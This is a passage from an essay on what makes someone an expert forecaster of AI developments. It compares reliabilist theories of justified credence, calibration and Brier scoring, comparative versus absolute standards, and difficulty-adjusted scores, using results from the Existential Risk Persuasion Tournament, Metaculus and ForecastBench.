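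If we accept that answer, a reliable forecaster may know next to nothing. Suppose that, for some lasting reason, 35% of the questions on a forecasting platform resolve as yes. A user who answers 35% to every question is perfectly reliable by Dunn's definition. That is tolerable if reliability is only one part of expertise, as it is for Grundmann, but reliability would be a poor definition of expertise by itself.

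### Credences that fit the evidence

Tang wants to know when a credence is justified, which is a slightly different question. He examines three reliabilist theories and rejects all of them:

- **Matching chances:** a credence is justified if it comes from a process whose credences mostly match the objective probabilities.
- **Calibration:** it is justified if it comes from a calibrated process.
- **Accuracy:** it is justified if it comes from a process with a low average Brier score.

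Tang challenges the standard of matching objective probabilities with the example of Jack, who 60% of the time asserts something he knows to be true and otherwise asserts something he knows to be false. If Jack's word is all we have to go on, a credence of 60% in what he says seems justified. But his claims may concern matters that are already settled, so their objective probabilities are 0 or 1 and our 60% never matches them. A forecaster can easily be in the same position, for example when a company has tested its new model but not published the score. The result is fixed, but an outsider may still be justified in giving 60% to a pass.

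Tang's objection to calibration again concerns base rates. A weather forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days and announces 20% every morning without looking at the latest data. She is calibrated, but once she has strong evidence of rain on Wednesday, her 20% for that day is no longer justified. Dunn replies that she is reliable but not powerful. This does not answer Tang's objection, which is that she ignores evidence she has. For a forecaster with no other data, 20% may be exactly right.

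Tang argues against measuring reliability by accuracy, because a process that ever gives a credence between 0 and 1 cannot have a perfect Brier score, and so none of its credences could be perfectly justified. Yet a person who sees what might be the silhouette of a horse does nothing wrong in being 60% sure that it is one. We could compare her process only with those available to her. But if "available" means physically possible, a perfect process is available and her 60% still falls short. If it means within her own abilities, the confused credences of a person unable to reason properly could be perfectly justified.

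In Tang's view, all three theories fail because they neglect the evidence on which a credence rests. His own theory, which he adapts from the philosopher William Alston, has two conditions. A credence of x in a claim is justified if and only if:

1. it rests on some ground, such that the objective probability of the claim, given that ground, is approximately x; and
2. the person has no more inclusive ground that would make the probability something else.

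The second condition deals with the weather forecaster, and with a person who is confident that an elephant is in front of her but has forgotten to consider that she took a drug that makes people hallucinate elephants. Tang defines "objective probability" as a hypothetical frequency, the share of similar cases in which the claim would be true. He avoids physical chances because, on some views, every chance in a deterministic universe is 0 or 1, so no forecast in between would be justified, however well it fitted the evidence.

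This looks like E2, the definition on which an expert sets her degrees of belief by her total evidence, but for Tang the right credence depends on how often claims with that kind of evidence turn out to be true. Two forecasters who read the same benchmark results and arrive at 10% and 60% can't both be approximately right if their forecasts belong in the same class of cases, whatever rules of reasoning they accept. This answers the threat of relativism in principle, but it doesn't show which forecaster is right.

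Richard Pettigrew argues in *What is justified credence?* (2018) that a theory of justification should explain why people value justified credences more than unjustified ones. Dunn and Tang both say that a justified credence matches a certain frequency, but neither explains why that match is valuable. A credence could also match many other numbers, such as the share of people with the same evidence who accept the claim. Pettigrew calls this the Connection Problem.

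Pettigrew's solution starts from the value of accuracy, meaning high credence in truths and low credence in falsehoods, which he measures with a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. A credence is justified if no other credence on the same ground has a noticeably better expected score, calculated with the objective probabilities. Because the rule is strictly proper, the credence with the best expected score is the objective probability of the claim given the ground. If that probability is 70%, the expected Brier score is 0.21 at a credence of 70% and gets worse as the credence moves away in either direction. Pettigrew therefore reaches the same verdicts as Tang, and he argues that Dunn's theory does too once each process includes the ground on which it operates. Matching credence to frequency matters because it is the most accurate policy available on a given ground.

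The same method gives a threshold for full belief, which Goldman had left vague. If a true belief has value R and a false one has value −W, with W greater than R, believing is the best attitude when the probability is above W/(R + W). For someone who thinks being wrong is three times as bad as being right is good, the threshold is 75%.

Pettigrew also corrects Tang's second condition. Suppose two people learn that a fair die landed on 2 or 3. One is told this directly, while the other is told separately that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1. Both give a 50% probability to an even number, based only on the die being fair. For the second person, adding "below 4" gives a more inclusive ground on which the probability is one third, so Tang's condition makes her credence unjustified and the other person's justified. Their total evidence is the same, so this can't be right. Pettigrew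 therefore separates two senses of justification. A credence may fit the ground on which a person actually bases it, or it may fit all the evidence she has. The base-rate forecaster who ignores the morning's data succeeds only in the first sense.

A's credences can be justified under all these theories. If A knows nothing about the ten events except that about 70% of events like them happen, then 70% is the best credence A could have about each. A can be justified despite having poor evidence, because justification depends on using the evidence one has well. B's advantage over A comes from having evidence that distinguishes the events, or from being able to interpret it. A definition of expertise has to count this advantage, unlike a theory of justified credence.

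### How the cases are grouped

Another objection to calibration is that it depends on how one groups the forecasts. If a forecaster never uses the same probability twice, each group contains one event, and the share that happened is 0 or 1. Her discrimination then equals the full uncertainty, however bad her forecasts were, and her calibration error equals her Brier score. To avoid this, people who measure calibration group nearby probabilities, as Dawid's "close to" implies, but the width of the groups can change the result.

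For example, E gives 60% to five events, four of which happen, and 80% to five others, three of which happen. With two groups, E has a calibration error of 0.04, and the events E thought less likely happen more often. If a single group covers all forecasts from 60% to 80%, the average forecast is 70%, seven of the ten events happen, and E looks perfectly calibrated.

One can also group forecasts by subject. Suppose five of A's ten events concern benchmark scores and all five happen, while the other five concern jobs and only two happen. A's 70% is then perfectly calibrated over all ten events, but far too low for benchmarks and far too high for jobs. Someone could truthfully call A a calibrated forecaster of AI and still mislead an audience that cares only about jobs.

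The total Brier score partly solves this problem because it doesn't depend on how forecasts are grouped. E's total is 0.24, which is worse than A's 0.21 and worse than the score E would get by always forecasting the overall frequency. So it is safer to compare forecasters by the total and use its components only to diagnose what went wrong. It doesn't help with dividing questions by subject, since someone still has to decide which questions to include in the average.

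Dunn notes that averages differ depending on which claims one scores, and he assumes that there is some non-arbitrary way to choose them, which leaves open how finely to divide a question. In one of his examples, a question has eleven possible answers, and a calibrated forecaster gives 50% to one and 5% to each of the others. Her refinement is about 0.066 (lower is better), which Dunn calls fairly good. But giving all eleven answers an equal chance would score about 0.083, so most of the low figure comes from having ten answers that are bound to be false. A forecast of the year AGI will arrive, scored year by year, would look impressive for the same reason.

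For Tang, the right group depends on how the person formed the credence. Following Alston, he thinks that a definite psychological mechanism produces each credence, and that the group consists of the cases in which that mechanism would take the same kind of input and give the same kind of output. He admits that this does not fully solve the generality problem, the difficulty of choosing the process type, but replies that every reliabilist theory faces it, including theories of full belief.

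### A probabilistic TL2, and one forecast of one event

TL2 combined a comparison with other people and an absolute requirement. For credences, an average score under a strictly proper rule can replace the comparison of true and false beliefs. It also avoids penalising researchers for having formed more beliefs than other people. The absolute requirement needs two replacements, a wide range of questions and a clear improvement on the overall frequency. This gives:

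**TL2 for credences:** a person is an expert about a domain if and only if, across a wide range of its important questions, including new ones,

1. her average Brier score is, or would be, better than most people's on the same questions; and
2. it is, or would be, much better than the score for giving every question the overall frequency.

By the formula for the three parts, the margin in the second condition equals discrimination minus calibration error, which is 0.2075 for B and 0 for A. If everyone else were like C and said 50% to everything, A would meet the first condition and fail the second, like Jones in Goldman's example. This may be a little hard on A, who did know that about 70% of the events would happen. In a field as new as advanced AI, knowing in advance how often the predicted events happen could be an achievement. A gets no credit for that under the second condition, because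 it uses the frequency that anyone can calculate afterwards.

The words "or would be" serve the same purpose as Dunn's nearby situations. They prevent a person from qualifying through a run of luck, and they allow someone to be an expert before her questions resolve. A track record is therefore only evidence of expertise, and it usually takes many outcomes to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

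Suppose a person gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by 2050, roughly what the medians in the LEAP survey imply, and has made no other forecast. Her Brier score will be 0.36 if AGI arrives by then and 0.16 if it does not. Neither result would show that 40% was mistaken. Whatever happens, a forecast of either 0% or 100% will beat hers, and with a single event only those two forecasts can be perfectly calibrated. So her score on this event can't settle whether she is an expert, and the definition has to include other cases.

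Tang and Pettigrew choose those cases differently. Tang discusses Ida, who is 90% sure that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher told her so. Darwin's birth is not repeatable, so Tang looks at the other things the teacher tells Ida about Darwin, and her credence may be justified if about 90% of them are true. By analogy, the person who says 40% for AGI would need to have given 40% to other claims in the same way, perhaps by extending trends in other technologies, and about 40% of those claims would have to be true. Part of this can be checked today, but the result depends on which technologies and trends are counted as examples of the same method.

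Pettigrew keeps the claim fixed and varies the situation. The forecaster's 40% is reliable if, among the nearby possible worlds where she has the same evidence, AGI arrives by 2050 in about 40%. We don't need to choose other technologies, but we will only ever observe one of those worlds. Facts she doesn't know may also have more or less settled the date already, in which case the share of nearby worlds where AGI arrives by 2050 is close to 0 or 1. Tang included other claims to avoid that result. Pettigrew says only that this share is "something like" Tang's objective probability, and for a single unrepeatable event the two could be very different.

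On either account, a person who gives a single probability for AGI needs a method that would also give her good probabilities elsewhere. By the definition above, those probabilities must also distinguish events that will happen from events that will not. Someone who picked 40% because it sounded moderate will receive the same score in 2050 as someone who reached 40% through years of study. Whether either is an expert depends on the forecasts they made, or would have made, about the rest of the domain.

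## Better than others or good enough

TL2 for credences requires an expert to forecast better than most people and also to forecast well, and a person can meet either demand without the other. Goldman's Jones and his astronomer with the new planet meet only the first demand, while native speakers of English, who are all good enough, meet only the second. Some forecasts about AI now have scores, so we can ask which of these cases the forecasters resemble.

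### Better than whom

Doing better than most people can be very easy. Fileva points out that anyone who has taken a university chemistry course probably knows more chemistry than most people, because most people have never taken one, but a single course does not make an undergraduate an expert. Eder and Brössel add that if beating most people were sufficient, 49% of a population could be experts in many domains. Any educated adult would qualify in a population with enough children.

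Fileva considers requiring a very high rank instead, such as the 99.99th percentile. This would exclude the undergraduate. About 800,000 of the world's eight billion people would qualify, probably including most machine-learning researchers if the domain is AI in general. But someone can rank high without knowing much. Even if nobody had any real insight into when AGI will arrive, the roughly 800,000 people with the least bad views on it would still qualify as experts.

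Fileva illustrates this problem with Democritus, the ancient Greek philosopher who thought that matter consists of atoms. He may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries, but she denies that this made him an expert on its composition. Goldman reaches the opposite verdict in a case with much the same structure, counting the best eighth-century physician as an expert for his period despite the physician's many false beliefs.

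Goldman and Fileva may be answering different questions. A sick person in the eighth century had to choose a physician and decide whether to take his medicine. If the best physician's treatments did more harm than good on average, she would have been right to prefer him to every other physician and also right to refuse them. Goldman's verdict fits her choice of physician, and Fileva's fits her decision about the medicine.

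The comparison class for AI forecasters can include mechanical rules as well as people. A researcher might easily beat the public and still forecast less accurately than such a rule.

### Good enough for what

An absolute threshold avoids the choice of a comparison class, but depending on where we set it, Newton may never have been an expert. Eder and Brössel report this objection from Watson, who argues that most of Newton's astrophysical beliefs were false. Watson suggests letting the threshold vary with time. Newton could then count as an expert, but a threshold that depends on what people could achieve at the time is close to a comparison with those people. It would also be easier for AI forecasters to meet in a period when everyone forecasts badly, because the threshold would be low.

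Grundmann thinks the comparative condition belongs to the meaning of the word "expert", so not everyone can be an expert at the same task. This rules out the view that most native speakers are experts on English. Watson objects to the condition with a thought experiment in which all the laypeople in a domain disappear. Most of the remaining experts would then no longer be better than most people, but it seems wrong to say they have lost their expertise.

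A milder version of this could really happen. An AI system has already won a season of the Metaculus Cup. If such systems became cheap and let everyone who used them forecast as well as a superforecaster, superforecasters would stop being experts under the comparative condition. People would no longer have a reason to seek them out, but would have as much reason as before to believe their forecasts, which would be just as accurate.

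### Ninety-five predictions without scores

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, made an early attempt to find out whether experts on AI stand out from other people. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The paper then compared how far ahead the dates were in the 62 predictions it labelled "expert" and the 33 it labelled "non-expert", but did not measure their accuracy.

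The expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no category of predictor stood out, though they acknowledged that experts might still be more accurate. Two groups can make the same average prediction even if one contains many more people who turn out to be right.

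Even this limited comparison was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published dataset had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. The "experts" therefore included non-experts who had relied on expert opinion, and the "non-experts" included researchers who had given a model or an argument. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

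Armstrong then recalculated the figures for four groups that Grace had defined by the predictors' occupations:

| Predictors | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups now look different. People working on AGI expected it soonest, and half of the predictions by people outside these fields put it more than 75 years away. Like the original comparison, this one doesn't test accuracy. AGI researchers may know something that other people don't, or optimists may be more likely to take up AGI research.

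The spread of the dates is more informative, and it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Predictions were often fifty years apart. Two dates that far apart can't both be nearly right, so many of the predictors had to be badly wrong. This limits how reliable the group could be in absolute terms, whatever the outcome.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, produced scores. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. The 172 questions covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.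 By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that happened. Three are scores that language models reached on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

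| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Domain experts did better on all four, giving two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If we treat each figure as a single forecast, the average logarithmic score is 1.55 for domain experts and 2.60 for superforecasters, where lower is better. Someone who had given 50% to each outcome would have scored 0.69. But all four things happened, so the comparison favours anyone who expects rapid progress in everything, and we can't tell from it how often domain experts expected progress that never came.

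The institute's accuracy scores do not have that defect, but they pool all 38 questions, including those on bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. The large difference over AI disappears in these scores. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The gap was not statistically significant.

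The climate questions suggest why. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, but superforecasters were closer. The price was $7.50 per kilogram, and the median forecasts were $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for domain experts. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and domain experts 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

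So domain experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. Four outcomes are too few to tell whether their advantage on AI came from knowing about AI or from a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field.

The verdict on the participants depends heavily on the comparison class:

| Comparison class | Result on the 38 questions | Did the forecasters do better? |
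|---|---|---|
| Educated members of the public | The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Other groups of participants | A gap of at most 0.18 standard deviations | No clear difference |
| A rule that nothing changes | Individuals did not beat it, and there is weak evidence that the median forecast did | Individuals no, the median perhaps |
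| A rule that the current trend continues | Neither individuals nor the median beat it | No |

If an expert only has to be more reliable than the public, a typical participant was an expert on these questions. She would probably have beaten a fully representative public by even more, because the institute's sample of the public was educated. If an expert has to be more reliable than the other participants, neither superforecasters nor domain experts qualify as a group.

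TL2 and the purely absolute version also need a threshold. TL2's threshold for credences is a clear improvement on the overall frequency, which the institute does not report. A simple baseline is a reasonable substitute because its score doesn't depend on what other people achieve. The typical individual fails if either baseline is the threshold. TL2 therefore denies expertise to many people who easily meet the comparative condition, as it does to Jones.

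Beating a simple baseline is a flawed threshold, though. The institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Always predicting no change is very accurate on such questions, so a good forecaster may do worse. The same rule would have done badly on the four AI outcomes, where scores rose much faster than people expected. The forecasters' published scores pool every subject, so we can't tell whether individuals beat the baselines on AI alone.

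The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This is roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles, much more than the gap between superforecasters and domain experts. TL2 doesn't cover this result because it defines when a *person* is an expert. Process reliabilism handles it better, since asking many forecasters and taking the median is a process with its own reliability, and it can meet a standard that the typical forecaster doesn't.

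### Panels and benchmarks

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose that each forecaster's error has a shared part *b* and an independent individual part with variance σ². The expected squared error is then b² + σ² for one forecaster and b² + σ²/n for the average of *n* forecasters. If b is 3 and σ is 4, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 25 and an average of 100 forecasters has 9.16. Adding more forecasters can never bring it below 9. Medians behave in much the same way, so if a whole panel expects AI to progress too slowly, its median will too.

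This seems to have happened to the LEAP panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's forecast of METR's measurements for the end of 2026 also seems too low. The figure METR published before the survey closed already covered 84% of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

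Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed crowd forecasts from the platform Metaculus on 69 resolved questions, from a set of 111 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned in 2019. The combined forecast also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but it overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. When Prieto pooled all the questions, the errors offset one another and he found no evidence of bias. He doubts that some of the non-benchmark measures are very informative about AI, since the computing questions partly concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

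The Metaculus forecasts on AI were only narrowly better than chance. They averaged 0.70 on the logarithmic score that Prieto used, where higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the possible range scores 0. The average for all resolved questions about quantities on the site was 2.17. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat chance. As with the 2022 tournament, whether the crowd passes depends heavily on the threshold, since it beat an even spread but did not match its own accuracy on other subjects. Holding it to that accuracy may be unfair, because the AI questions may have been harder.

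Not all forecasters underestimate benchmark progress. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one forecaster graded her answers to a December 2024 survey of eleven questions about AI in 2025. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. This is a very small sample, but it counts against adjusting every AI forecaster's predictions towards faster benchmark progress and slower practical effects.

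### Whom to prefer and whether to believe

A layperson can use the comparative standard to decide which expert to trust more, and the absolute standard to decide whether to believe that expert. Goldman separated these decisions in a note to his 2001 paper, where he distinguished giving one expert more credence than another from accepting one expert's view outright.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions about AI, and their average Brier scores are 0.28 and 0.32. The forecaster with 0.28 is preferable, but a layperson who adopted that forecaster's probabilities would do worse than if she answered 50% to every question, which would score 0.25. If ten forecasters all score 0.05, she has no reason to prefer one over another, but she can safely rely on any of them.

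One of the tournament's unresolved questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, shows the difference. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%. Domain experts did better on the four AI outcomes, which is some reason to prefer 9% to 1% but much less reason to believe 9%. Domain experts also gave too little probability to rapid progress, so the best estimate may be higher. In addition, a test that depends on one philosopher's judgement is not much like a benchmark.

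Goldman expected forecasting to be unusually difficult. In *Expertise*, he says readers took a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to show that the average political expert predicts no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock's later work found that superforecasters have real skill, but Goldman calls their superiority relatively modest. He also notes that weather forecasts are quite accurate one or two days ahead but not eight. The best eight-day forecaster in the country is worth preferring to all the others, but her forecast is still too unreliable to plan a wedding around.

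One objection to the division between preferring and believing is that the comparative condition doesn't tell a layperson whom to prefer, because two people who both beat the majority may still disagree. This is correct, and the tournament illustrates it. Comparison with the public gives her reason to prefer almost any participant to an untrained neighbour, but the groups of participants scored too closely for her to choose between them. She needs to compare the candidates with one another, and if they score equally well, the median of their forecasts is a better choice than any single forecast.

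Another objection is that belief in a forecast comes in degrees, so the absolute standard is also a comparison. In the example of the two Brier scores, the layperson rejected both forecasters because answering 50% to everything did better. "Good enough" would then mean "better than what I would have thought anyway". This seems right for someone who only wants the most accurate credence available.

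But a person can't learn from a ranking alone whether to take a forecaster's numbers at face value. Suppose the best AI forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, and 40% of them happen. Someone who knows only that it is the best will adopt 10% and be badly misled, while someone who knows its calibration curve can read 10% as 40%. Calibration depends on how well forecasts match outcomes, so having worse competitors doesn't improve it. Sarma and colleagues report that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

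A forecaster therefore doesn't need to be an expert for someone to reasonably believe her forecast, in the sense of adopting its probability. Forecaster A gave 70% to all ten events, and seven of them happened. A is not an expert under TL2 for credences, but a layperson who knew nothing else about those events could reasonably adopt A's 70%. Calibration is the absolute standard for relying on someone's probabilities, and expertise also requires discrimination.

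A third objection, which draws on Armstrong and Sotala, is that comparison with peers also bears on whether to believe a forecaster. People listen to experts because of their training and experience. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if others with the same training and experience reach the opposite conclusion, the conclusions can't come from the training and experience, and we should discount them. On this view, we have little reason to believe a forecaster who is no better than peers who disagree with her, however much better than the public they all are.

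This is too strong as a general rule, because two forecasters with different evidence can give the same event 10% and 40% and both be well calibrated. The rule is more convincing for confident predictions of a date, where disagreement limits how many forecasters can be right. In both cases, disagreement is evidence about how reliable the forecasters are in absolute terms, but it doesn't make the standard comparative.

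Finally, one could object that "good enough" has no fixed meaning, because it depends on what the forecast is for. A government might reasonably start a cheap programme to monitor AI based on a forecaster's probabilities, but not trust them enough to close an industry. Pettigrew's threshold for full belief varies in the same way, and is higher the worse it would be to be wrong. So, by the absolute standard, the same forecaster can be good enough for one person and not for another. But for each of them, whether she is good enough depends on her accuracy and on what they stand to lose, and doesn't change if every other forecaster gets worse.

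## Which questions count, and how hard they are

Any average, whether a truth-ratio or a Brier score, depends on which questions go into it. TL2 for credences compares people on the same important questions. In practice, forecasters answer different questions, and most choose their own.

Suppose a forecaster has 100 beliefs about the future of AI and 60 are true. She then adds 300 trivial predictions, such as that a particular ten-year-old chatbot will not win a Nobel Prize this year, and all of them come true. Her truth-ratio rises from 60% to 90%, though she knows no more about where AI is going than before.

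A similar distortion can happen without any padding. F and G have each answered 100 questions:

| Questions | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard | 2 of 10 right (20%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
| All | 83 of 100 right (83%) | 59 of 100 right (59%) |

G did better than F on both the easy and the hard questions, but has a much lower truth-ratio because most of G's questions were hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If G had kept the same success rates on F's mix of questions, G would have got about 90% right against F's 83%. On G's mix, F would have got 34% right against G's 59%.

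TL1 also wrongly ranks F above G, because F has more true beliefs (83 to 59) and fewer false ones (17 to 41). The absolute requirement in TL2 doesn't help, since F has the larger body of truths. F may have been unlucky, because someone who gets half of such hard questions right in the long run will still get two or fewer out of ten right about 5% of the time. But nothing in the record supports ranking F above G.

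Padding concerns the importance of questions, and Simpson's paradox concerns their difficulty. Predicting whether the last digit of a benchmark score will be even is as hard as predicting a coin toss, but the answer is unimportant. It is easy to predict whether AI companies will release better systems next year, but the answer matters to many people's plans. Correcting a score for one property therefore doesn't correct it for the other.

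### Important to whom

In *Expertise*, Goldman adds the proviso that only comparatively important beliefs should count. Although he couldn't define importance, this excludes the 300 predictions about the chatbot. It doesn't determine how much more a prediction about catastrophe should count than one about a benchmark.

Goldman's measure of knowledge has the same gap. In his 1999 article *Social Epistemology*, a person whose credence in a true claim rises from 0.40 to 0.80 comes to possess more of the truth, whatever the claim is about. In *Knowledge in a Social World*, published the same year, he judged a practice by how much it improves people's answers to questions that interest them, so a true belief about something nobody wants to know adds little or nothing.

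These proposals can disagree about which questions count. The details of how companies train language models matter for understanding AI, but they may not interest a translator wondering whether to change careers. She wants to know about the demand for translators, which tells a researcher little about how AI works.

Different audiences may also have reason to prefer different forecasters. Suppose H has an average Brier score of 0.10 on questions about benchmarks and 0.30 on questions about jobs, while J scores 0.20 on both. A software company that gives benchmarks 80% of the weight and jobs 20% should prefer H, whose weighted score is 0.14 against J's 0.20. A labour ministry with the opposite weights should prefer J, because H's weighted score is then 0.26.

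So there may be no single best forecaster of AI. I don't think this makes expertise subjective in a way that should worry a reliabilist. Once the weights are fixed, which forecaster scores better is a matter of fact, and Goldman already let the speaker choose the comparison class.

A harder problem is that "interest" can mean either curiosity or having something at stake. Many people are curious about the year AGI will arrive. They more often have a stake in what happens to their work and safety, which might change a great deal before any system meets a definition of AGI, or very little afterwards. Reading "interest" as stakes fits Goldman's own reason for linking expertise to truth, which is that people consult experts to get answers they need. But people are often wrong about what will affect them, so someone else would have to judge their stakes, and in the case of AI that judgement is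 partly a forecast.

Weighting questions by stakes would also give catastrophes far more weight than anything else, which would make a forecaster's score noisier. Suppose she answers 100 questions, and one counts 99 times as much as each of the others. If the questions are independent and equally noisy, the effective number of questions is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 198² / 9,900, or about 4. Her weighted score is then roughly as informative as a score on four equally weighted questions, and half of it depends on one outcome.

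### Correcting for difficulty

Forecasters who know how scoring works have a reason to avoid hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p), with p below 50%, should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p if she wants to improve her average. This holds even if she knows every probability perfectly. If she correctly says q, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is worse than her average whenever q lies between p and 1 − p. With an average of 0.09, for example, she should skip everything between 10% and 90%. She would forecast whether AGI will arrive next month, but not whether it will arrive by 2045.

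Researchers have several ways to remove this advantage. In the formulas below, b is the forecaster's Brier score on a question.

| Method | Formula | Source of the difficulty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill score | 1 − (average b ÷ baseline's average Brier score) | A simple baseline's errors |
| Relative Brier score | b − Brier score of the combined forecast | The crowd's error |
| Standardised Brier score | (b − mean of all forecasters' scores) ÷ their standard deviation | The average forecaster's error |
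| Metaculus peer score | 100 × (ln p − ln m), where p is the probability she gave to what happened and m is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities for it | The other forecasters' probabilities |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | b − γ + γ̄, where γ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is the mean difficulty of a reference set | A market's error or a statistical model |

Using the skill score means assuming that a question is hard for people when it is hard for the baseline, which is often false. In the 2022 tournament, a baseline that predicted no change was hard to beat on slow-moving quantities but would have been easy to beat on the AI benchmarks.

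According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), the skill score is commonly used even though it is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the baseline gives an event a 10% chance, and a forecaster agrees. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. If someone calculates her skill on each question and averages the results, her Brier score is divided by the baseline's each time, so her errors count 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. She then gets her best expected score by forecasting about 0.1% instead of 10%. Dividing her long-run average Brier score by the baseline's mostly removes this distortion.

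Peer-relative scores compare a forecaster with other people instead of with the baseline. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used the standardised version because users of its forecasting platform could choose which questions to answer. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared each forecast with the median of the 11 before it, all from different people. This also makes the timing fairer, since someone forecasting the day before an outcome usually knows more than someone who answered six months earlier.

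All these scores assume that the peers on different questions are equally good. If the strongest forecasters gather on the hardest questions, a person can score below average there and above average among novices on an easier topic, with no change in her ability. Standardising adds another problem when nearly everyone agrees on a question, because the standard deviation is then tiny and a small difference can look very large. With a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.005, a Brier score of 0.030 is four standard deviations worse than average, though it is excellent in absolute terms.

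### Item response models

Psychologists who design school tests had the same problem, since pupils who sit different papers need comparable marks. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give a version for forecasting. After transforming the Brier scores so that the errors are roughly normally distributed, it fits:

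score = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error

Here t is the time left until the question resolves. The question's difficulty is b₀ when resolution is far away and falls to b₁ just before it, and b₂ controls how quickly it falls. The forecaster's skill is θ, on a scale where the average forecaster is 0, and λ is how strongly skill affects the score on that question. Forecasting questions differ in which levels of skill they can separate, just as a very easy sum can separate weak pupils from average ones but not average pupils from brilliant ones.

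The model can therefore give informative questions more weight than routine ones, which subtracting an average cannot do. But it needs a lot of data. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend it mainly when most forecasters have answered most of the questions, and think standardised Brier scores may be more practical in open tournaments.

It also gives each person a single θ. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on climate. A single number would average over that difference, which somebody looking for an expert on AI would want to see.

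### The ForecastBench adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. New questions appear every two weeks, so systems tested a year apart answer different ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this is why they replaced the plain Brier score with a difficulty-adjusted version.

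They estimate a question's difficulty, γ, in one of two ways. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, γ is the Brier score of the market's forecast. For questions generated from data series, they fit a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question (γ), and noise.

The subtraction moves G ahead of F. If we treat each of their beliefs as a credence of 1, the Brier score is the share of errors, 0.17 for F and 0.41 for G. We can take the difficulty of each kind of question to be the average of their two error rates, which is 0.075 for easy questions and 0.65 for hard ones. The average difficulty is then 0.1325 for F's questions and 0.535 for G's. With a reference set that is half easy and half hard, γ̄ is 0.3625, and the adjusted scores are 0.40 for F and 0.24 for G.

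Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown these scores as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

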